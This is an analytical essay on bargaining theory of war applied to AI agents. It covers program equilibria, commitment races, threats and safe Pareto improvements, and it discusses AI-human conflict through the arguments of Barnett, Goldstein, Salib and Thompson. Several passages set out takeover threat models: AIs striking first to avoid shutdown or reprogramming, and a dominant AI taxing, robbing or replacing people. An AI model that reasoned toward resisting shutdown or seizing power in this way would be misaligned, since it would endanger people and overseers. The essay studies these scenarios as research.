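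Ordinary game theory often assumes that players can predict each other correctly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that players who know each other well enough to do this could often also reveal their code, and so reach a better outcome.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since a single extra space in the other program's code makes it attack. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour rather than its exact code. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it doesn't attack, whatever the other program does. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

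When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. The chain lasts 20 steps on average and ends when one of the simulated programs holds back unconditionally. Every program in the chain copies that choice, so both sides hold back. A program that always attacks gets 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. It could have had 3 by holding back.

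These results show that cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that program equilibria cover every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, and many of these are lopsided. For example, A could submit a program that attacks half the time if B always holds back, and every time otherwise. If B always holds back, A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. B has reason to accept this, because resisting would leave it with at most 1.

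### Hidden strength

Hidden strength is harder to deal with than wishful thinking or bad analysis, because an agent that proves its strength may also reveal where it is vulnerable. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who measure the army's strength will also find the weak point.

This can cause a war, as it did in the earlier example of hidden strength. A offered B 0.2, and in the one case in five where B was strong, it refused and fought.

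Now suppose that if A made a surprise strike on B's weak point, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.3, but if A struck the wrong place, A would lose 0.15. A won't strike on a guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. But if a strong B lets the inspectors in, A will offer it 0.7, no more than B could expect from war, and then strike the weak point. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the sides fight.

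The two sides can avoid this if B can make its disclosure conditional. B's program reads A's program and reveals B's secrets only if A's program is certain to ignore the weak point and give B an agreed share. Suppose that share is 0.75 if B is strong and 0.21 if B is weak.

| | Single offer by A | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong B gets | 0.7, from war | 0.75 |
| Weak B gets | 0.2 | 0.21 |
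| A expects | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Chance of war | 20% | 0 |

When B could prove nothing about itself, no procedure could bring the risk of war below 11 percent. Here the risk is zero, because a weak B cannot pretend to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that agents that can make both their actions and their disclosures conditional always have an efficient equilibrium available, though they may not reach it.

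They also describe a way for agents to read each other's code without leaking secrets. Each agent puts a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents have agreed to reveal. If one of them tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

To stop the programs from simulating each other forever, DiGiovanni and Clifton, like Oesterheld, have each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. This leaves the programs slightly open to exploitation, but if the probability is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

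The practical obstacles are much bigger. B has to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and agents trained by different companies may not be able to understand each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present AI system or human institution is transparent enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language models have both cooperated and deceived in games where they can read each other's programs.

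Greater capability could therefore remove this cause of war, but only if agents' ability to prove things improves faster than their ability to fake proof. There is little evidence so far about which will improve faster.

### Broken promises and surprise attacks

The ability to make binding commitments would solve the problem of the rising rival, because B could prove that it would keep accepting the 70–30 division after it became stronger. Rivals could use the same kind of proof to enforce a disarmament treaty, so they would no longer have to choose between fighting and paying for deterrence forever.

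Being able to see each other's motives would also help with the fear of attack. In the Hobbesian trap example, about 85 percent of pairs would find that neither side wanted to start a war. The remaining pairs, which contain at least one hawk, would need a binding treaty, and even the hawks would sign it.

These solutions work only if the promise lasts. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent may change its code after the other side inspects it. B would have to prove that it will not rewrite itself and that it has no hidden copy that never agreed to the treaty. Rapid invention could also make power shift faster, leaving less time to work out an agreement.

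In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives three reasons why very capable agents might still fail to solve problems of information and trust.

1. Becoming transparent may be slow and expensive. An agent that spends a year redesigning itself so that others can read it may fall behind a rival that spends the year getting stronger.
2. Agents may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or build trustworthy successors. During that time, they might be little better than people at avoiding war.
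3. Some facts may be too complicated to prove cheaply. The only way to find out how willing a huge civilisation is to fight might be to run an expensive simulation of it.

The first two concern the early years of advanced AI and are the most worrying, because an early war could prevent the agents from ever reaching the safer stage. The third is less serious, because a simulation only has to use fewer resources than a war.

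### The race to commit first

In hard bargaining, by contrast, the ability to bind oneself is part of the problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. Each learns of the other's demand only after a delay, so both may lock in 60 percent before either notices.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight would leave each agent with 20 on average. If only one locks in its demand, the other accepts 40. If neither does, they split the resource evenly. An agent that thinks its rival will lock in a demand with probability q compares the following:

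- Locking in is worth 60(1 − q) + 20q.
- Waiting is worth 50(1 − q) + 40q.

Locking in is better for one side if q, the probability that the other side locks in, is below one third. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each locks in one third of the time, so both lock in and fight in one case out of nine. They do so even though neither has any secrets about its strength and both would keep any promise they made.

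Making each demand conditional, so that an agent drops it on finding that the other has made an incompatible one, may not prevent conflict. DiGiovanni explains that a rival that knows an agent will drop its demand has a strong reason to insist on a large share, so the agent may decide to insist as well.

Letting agents read each other's programs does not solve the problem either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that have to agree on a time for their employers to meet.

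| Agreed time | Value to the first employer | Value to the second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each employer might expect the other to use a program that demands its own favourite slot unless the other program never gives way. The best reply is a program that never gives way. If both employers reason like this, the meeting does not take place. The programs can read each other perfectly, but by then it is too late for the employers to choose different ones.

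Foresight can even be a disadvantage. If A is known to predict B's demands and adapt to them, B gains by demanding more. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, studies what agents might do about this. In the model, the final bargaining starts only when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. Before then, an agent can do three kinds of things:

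- commit itself fully or partly, for example by ruling out any share below 50 percent
- open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, by thinking longer or developing new abilities

An agent that cuts off communication cannot be influenced by an early demand, so its rival has less reason to make one. But the rival may do the same, and then both must bargain without knowing what the other has demanded, like Schelling's buyer and seller with their letters.

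In the model, all commitments are fully believable and there is no private information, yet the agents can still end up in conflict. The model does not estimate how often they would. DiGiovanni also does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, because each can choose sensibly given what it expects of the other, and both expectations can be wrong. More intelligence should make those expectations more accurate, but it also lets each agent commit sooner, so it could make this cause of war weaker or stronger.

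### Threats

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose A threatens to destroy property worth 20 to B unless B pays 10, and carrying out the threat would cost A 5. B can refuse if A cannot bind itself, since A would lose 5 and gain nothing by going ahead. If A can bind itself, B is better off paying 10 than losing 20.

B could protect itself by proving in advance that it never pays when threatened. But A may not know this when it makes the threat, and A can expect to gain from threatening without being sure that B will pay. If B refuses with probability r, A's average gain is 10(1 − r) − 5r, which is positive as long as r is below two thirds. If half of all victims refuse, A gains 2.5 on average from each threat, while the average damage to both sides is 12.5.

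Clifton therefore warns that making commitments more believable could increase total losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove some of its causes. A partial improvement may encourage more threats before it makes peace treaties reliable.

### Making failed bargains less costly

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to limit the damage when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

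In the race to commit, each agent could add a clause to its program that commits it to honour the result of a simulated war, instead of fighting a real one, if their demands clash and the other agent has the same clause. Both still demand 60, but a clash now gives each an average of 50 instead of 20. They do not need to agree on a fair division, which is what agents with different ideas of fairness are most likely to fight over.

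A related proposal, the surrogate goal, deals with threats. An agent designs its successor to care about something harmless, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds on a computer. The successor responds to a threat to simulate clouds just as it would to a threat against its real interests. If the harmless threat is also slightly easier to carry out, a blackmailer will prefer it, and nobody is hurt if the successor refuses to give in and the blackmailer follows through.

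Agents may have good reasons to reject such arrangements. Whatever its rival does, an agent with the simulated-war clause does better by locking in a demand for 60, so both will do it every time. This is harmless between two agents that have the clause, but an agent that keeps making the same demand of agents without it will get into more real wars. Its rivals may also worry that the protection will lead it to demand even more, much as insured drivers may take less care.

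DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to accept the clause only from a partner whose demands are the same whether or not they take part. A stricter test would require the partner to demand no more than it would have if it had known they would refuse. An agent that demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 from a rival it knew would refuse, passes the first test but fails the stricter one. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter test is necessary.

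The agents must also choose the same improvement, and that choice can restart the original quarrel. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of outcomes it would accept if bargaining fails. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by accepting improvements up to a floor, which is the least it could get in any efficient outcome. The floor is 1 for each of the two employers, so they can meet in slot 3 instead of not meeting at all.

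This guarantee is most useful when war would be most destructive. In a dispute over territory, one efficient outcome is to give the rival everything without a fight, so the guarantee is no better than surrender. That does not help in the island example, where both sides expect more from fighting. But if war did 200 worth of damage to each side, fighting would be worth −140 to A and −160 to B, and a guarantee of 0 would be much better.

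The proof assumes that players commit simultaneously and that nobody bargains harder against a player for being willing to renegotiate. The second assumption is plausible if players examine each other's programs closely, but some might demand more from anyone who has a renegotiation clause. DiGiovanni has also pointed out that the published method offers the fallback even to aggressive partners, who then have little to lose by being aggressive. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this flaw, but he says the fix still needs checking.

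Some versions require less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on promises, such as a promise not to use a certain kind of action. If one side breaks its promise, the other side can see that afterwards.

Agents could also make these arrangements impossible by accident. Developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, which is usually a sensible precaution. But if a war had killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even to limit further damage.

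### Agents that do not mind fighting

Greater capability does little to restrain leaders who gain from war while others suffer its losses. An intelligent and loyal AI adviser would tell the most biased leader in Jackson and Morelli's example that war was worthwhile. Citizens might use AI to monitor their leaders or hold them to stricter rules, but the leaders could use it too.

The agents may also want things that make peace difficult. Clifton considers spite, in which an agent gets satisfaction from another's losses. In the island example, the bargaining range shrinks if each side subtracts part of the other's payoff from its own.

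| Weight each side puts on the other's loss | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 to 75 |
| 0.5 | 55 to 65 |
| 1 | None (both are indifferent at exactly 60) |

Complete spite is unlikely, but partial spite narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, so the other causes of war can more easily eliminate that range. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept anything less than the settlement they want. Two such agents with different ideas of a good settlement would behave as if they had committed to incompatible demands, even if neither had chosen to commit to anything.

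Training could produce spite unintentionally. If developers keep the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed either by doing well itself or by harming the others. Payne's simulated nuclear crises, in which every game had a winner and a loser, would reward such harm if developers used them for training. Clifton suggests identifying and removing such training environments, as long as this does not make the agents less competitive.

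## Does the argument protect the weak from the strong?

The AIs that race to commit first are equally strong. If one side is much stronger, there is usually still a range of deals that both prefer to war, but the stronger side gets nearly the whole prize in those deals.

Suppose the strong side has a 95 percent chance of winning a war. Fighting would do damage worth 2 percent of the prize to the strong side and 4 percent to the weak side. War is then worth 95 − 2 = 93 percent of the prize to the strong side and 5 − 4 = 1 percent to the weak side. The weak side will accept any share above 1 percent, and the strong side will concede at most 7 percent. If the strong side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the weak side ends up with about 1 percent.

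The weak side's starting share of the land doesn't affect how much it can keep without a war. If it holds 30 percent, the strong side would rather fight than leave it with more than 7 percent, so the weak side has to give up at least 23 percentage points to avoid a war. Nobody dies and the outcome is efficient, but the weak side has lost more than three quarters of its land.

### How power sets the terms

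The most that the weak side can get is its own chance of winning plus the strong side's cost of war.

| Strong side's chance of winning | Cost of war to the strong side | Cost of war to the weak side | Weak side's share in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 40 to 60% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 to 25% |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 to 7% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 to 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.2% |

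In the last two rows, the weak side would rather surrender everything than fight. The harm it can do to the strong side protects it, while its own losses in a war only lower what it will settle for. If fighting did 0.20 of harm to the strong side instead of 0.02, the weak side could get up to 25 percent, even though it would still lose the war 19 times out of 20.

Finland may have gained by resisting the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad, and Finland refused. Finland lost the war that followed and gave up about a tenth of its land, more than the Soviet Union had first asked for. But more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers died, several times the Finnish losses, and Finland stayed independent. The three Baltic states let Soviet troops in without a fight that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940.

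### When no deal remains

Peace can also be expensive for the strong side, which may have to guard against a revolt, for example, or keep an army on the border. Suppose this expense is k, and winning a war would end it. In peace, the strong side gets the prize minus the weak side's share and k, so the most it will concede falls from 0.07 to 0.07 − k. The weak side still needs at least 0.01, so a deal exists only if k is less than 0.06, the two sides' combined cost of war.

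If k is 0.08, the strong side prefers war even if the weak side hands over everything it owns. The weak side might lower k by disarming, but it would then depend on the strong side's promise not to attack. Leaving a rival in place can also be harmful if that rival will become stronger later, which is the motive for preventive war.

### Melos, 416 BC

The most famous discussion of submission is the Melian dialogue in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice. They said that it mattered only between equals and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

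The envoys then argued much as a bargaining theorist would. If Melos submitted, it would avoid the worst, and Athens would gain by not having to destroy it. The Melians could keep their land if they joined the Athenian alliance and paid tribute. They offered to remain neutral instead, but the Athenians replied that their other subjects would take a neutral Melos as a sign of weakness. Athens therefore had a reason to refuse that had little to do with the island itself.

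The Melians refused to submit, hoping for help from the gods and Sparta. Athens besieged them, and they surrendered that winter. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take the land. Sparta eventually won the war, and in 405 BC its commander Lysander returned the surviving Melians to their island.

Thucydides was in exile at the time and composed the speeches himself, so they may not be close to what the envoys said. But the terms and the outcome fit the theory. The available deal would have spared both sides the siege, but it required Melos to give up its independence. The Melians either overestimated their chances or thought independence was worth the risk of destruction.

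### The Chatham Islands, 1835

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing that they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived on a European ship, carrying guns. The Moriori met to decide what to do. Some of the younger men wanted to fight because the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers, but the elders persuaded them to keep the law and share the islands' resources.

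The newcomers claimed the islands by right of conquest, killed more than 200 people and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population, which had probably been between 1,600 and 2,000, had fallen to 101 by 1862.

Sharing would have been far better for the Moriori than what happened, and it would have spared the invaders even a small fight. But an attacker loses almost nothing by fighting a group that will not fight back, so it has almost no reason to concede anything. This puts the weak side near the bottom row of the first table.

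### A ruler's interest in live subjects

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why a conqueror might still restrain itself. He compared a roving bandit, who takes everything a village has and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who robs the same village every year. The stationary bandit has reason to leave people enough to keep working, and even to protect them from other bandits. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects seemed to prefer his heavy taxes to raids by roving bandits.

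Suppose villagers produce 100 units of goods when nobody taxes them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. At a 90 percent tax, they produce only 10 units and the ruler collects 9. He collects the most at 50 percent, when they produce 50 units and he takes 25. A ruler who cares only about his own revenue would therefore stop well short of taking everything, but the villagers would keep only a quarter of what they would have had without him.

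This restraint depends on the ruler expecting to stay and on the villagers' work being worth more to him than their land would be without them. It can fail even when both conditions seem to hold. The conquerors of the Chatham Islands had a use for living Moriori, whom they made grow potatoes, but the Moriori population still fell by more than 90 percent in under thirty years, partly because of disease.

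Rival powers can protect the weak too, because subjects may flee to a milder ruler and a threatened country may find an ally. Siam stayed independent in the late nineteenth century partly because Britain and France each wanted a buffer between their colonies. But Siam had to give up Laos and other large territories to the two empires. Rivals can also agree to divide a weaker country among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland between 1772 and 1795.

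### Trade does not guarantee a living

A strong side may also prefer to trade with the weak one. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 meals or 1,000 computer chips in an hour, and a person can make one meal or one chip. The machine gives up 10 chips for every meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes meals and trades them to the machine for 5 chips each, both do better than they could alone. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in making meals.

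The argument shows that trade leaves the person better off than no trade, but not that the person can live on the earnings. The machine does an hour of the person's work in a hundredth of an hour, so its owner will never pay more for that hour than the machine time would cost. If machine time costs 2 dollars an hour, the person can earn at most 2 cents an hour. Someone who owns a field can at least eat what it grows, but a renter may lose the field to a machine's owner who can pay more for the land.

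Horses are a common example. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, and they probably still had a comparative advantage in some work. But for most of them, that work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs with goals unlike ours would lose less by compromising with people than by fighting them.

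1. Economic models of war already assume that the two sides don't care about each other, and they still don't predict war as the normal outcome.
2. The costs of war keep the peace in these models, and this does not require shared values or equal power.
3. An AI that can own property and sell its work can buy what it wants. Attempting to take over the world is risky, because the AI may fail and lose everything.
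4. AIs would also depend on stable laws. They will become obsolete in their turn, so they have reason not to start a custom of robbing those who can no longer defend themselves.

Barnett accepts that a war between people and AIs is plausible but does not think it is the most likely outcome.

His second point is correct, since Fearon's theorem requires neither shared values nor equal strength. But relative strength greatly affects the terms of the compromise. If AIs were almost certain to defeat humanity and would lose 1 percent of the world's resources by fighting, fear of war would lead them to concede little more than 1 percent. Farming alone now uses about a third of the world's land. A tiny share of a vastly richer economy might still support people comfortably, but they would need food in the years before the economy became that rich.

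The argument about obsolete AIs is harder to assess. Societies rarely rob their pensioners, even though pensioners could do little to stop them. But the communist governments of Russia and China seized landlords' estates and kept enforcing the laws that suited them. AIs could likewise see people as a separate class, and think that taking from people sets no precedent for taking from AIs.

### Why bargaining with AIs might fail

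In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the same theory to reach a gloomier conclusion. He agrees that a range of deals would exist but thinks the usual obstacles to reaching one would be worse between AI and humanity than between states.

The first obstacle is a lack of information about who would win. Governments can count a rival's tanks and study its past wars, but there has never been a war between people and AIs. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be used to calculate its chance of victory, and AIs often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. This uncertainty would not cause war if both sides drew the same conclusions, but Goldstein expects them to disagree, because AIs may analyse evidence differently and many people may refuse to believe that a machine could beat them.

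The second obstacle is that power would shift quickly. AIs tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may begin to improve themselves. People could then expect any deal to become worse for them later. Some of the most obvious concessions, such as an AI accepting an off-switch or people letting it improve itself, would also change the balance of power. Compromise on these points is difficult because the side that gains power could use it to demand more.

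Goldstein adds that a war with AIs might be hard to keep limited. He models the choice to show restraint as a stag hunt, in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Enemies have often settled on obvious limits, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, because each could expect the other to observe them too. AIs may have no civilians or cities that people could agree to spare, and the computers they run on may be in the middle of human cities. One of his proposals is to give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica.

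He assumes that AIs have roughly human-level power and that each side can act as a group. He says that such models do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side's losses from fighting approach zero as the difference in power grows. The dangerous period he describes could therefore be short. Each side in a conflict might also include both people and AIs.

Goldstein gives good reasons to expect a large shift in power, but he does not estimate whether it would be large enough to make war unavoidable. This is the most important gap in the argument. A rising rival makes war unavoidable only if its prospects grow by more than the two sides would lose by fighting. A war between people and AIs could be extremely destructive, which would leave room for deals even if power shifted quickly.

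### Small contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under current law, they argue, an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram an AI that pursues its own goals. An AI that expects this has reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have reason to do the same. The two sides are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other.

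A right not to be shut down would not solve this. It would benefit the AIs only by making people worse off, so the AIs would expect people to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. A contract not to go to war would also fail, because nobody could enforce it after a successful attack.

But courts can enforce small contracts. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a sale that, without a contract, has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The buyer and the seller would each get 3 if both kept their word, but neither does. If the seller can sue, a buyer who refuses to pay ends up with 2, so both keep their word.

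Many such exchanges would give both sides something to lose in a war. Suppose people and AIs each own assets worth 100. Fighting costs each side 30, and a surprise attack wins everything with probability 0.9. Attacking a peaceful rival is then worth 0.9 × 200 − 30 = 150, more than the 100 the attacker already has. If trade is also worth 10 a year to each side, its total value to each is 200 with a discount factor of 0.95. Peace is then worth 300 to each side, which is more than the 150 from attacking.

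Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in this example. If both sides attack, each gets 0.5 × 200 − 30 = 70, while a side that holds back and is attacked expects −10. A side therefore does better by attacking if it thinks its rival is more than 65 percent likely to attack, even though both would prefer to trade. Contracts would make war from fear much less likely but would not rule it out.

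The proposal also assumes that the winner of a war would lose the benefits of trade. If AIs could take people's land and machines and then do all of people's work more cheaply, the AIs would lose nothing by ending the trade. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power" and think comparative advantage could keep people useful long after AIs surpass them. But people could remain useful and still earn too little to live on.

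Owning property might help AIs become powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein expect the incentive to keep trading to outweigh this danger. They add that courts could punish an AI for fraud or violence if it had property to lose. But an AI that has grown too strong for the courts can ignore a judgment, and others can then rely on its contracts only while it wants to keep trading.

### Would a dominant AI rob people or tax them?

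In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models an AI that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. For example, it wants zinc, which people produce. In his first case, governments can punish the AI, and it buys the zinc as long as people would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it. He then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish.

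If there are several such AIs, people can move to whichever takes least, so each has reason to hold back. If there is only one, it has the same interest in its subjects as Olson's stationary bandit. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, T what it gets each period from a moderate tax, and s what it gets in every later period after people have lost everything and produce little. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

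δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI taxes instead of stealing if its discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can survive indefinitely through backups. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed, could make a very powerful AI more likely to steal.

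He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and the AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. He takes the idea from Peter Leeson's research on precolonial west central Africa, where weak producers traded with bandits on credit. When buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 8, the AI will pay in advance if its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.8.

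Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't punish the AI, can't escape it, and the AI is too impatient. But his argument depends on human output remaining worth taking. Like Salib and Goldstein, he relies on comparative advantage to support that assumption.

His model of a single dominant AI leaves out the possibility that the AI could replace people. For example, it might be able to spend 50 to remove them and use their land for machines that yield 60 per period.

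| The AI's choice | Total value if δ = 0.5 | Total value if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax people | 80 | 400 |
| Steal everything | 110 | 190 |
| Replace people with machines | 70 | 550 |

The impatient AI steals from people and the patient one replaces them, so patience makes people worse off here. If the machines yielded only 30 per period, replacing people would be worth 250 to the patient AI, and it would tax people instead. How a dominant AI would treat people therefore depends heavily on whether anything else could make better use of their land.

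Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might still harm them while pursuing its own goals, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. To do that, they would need something it wanted and could not simply take.
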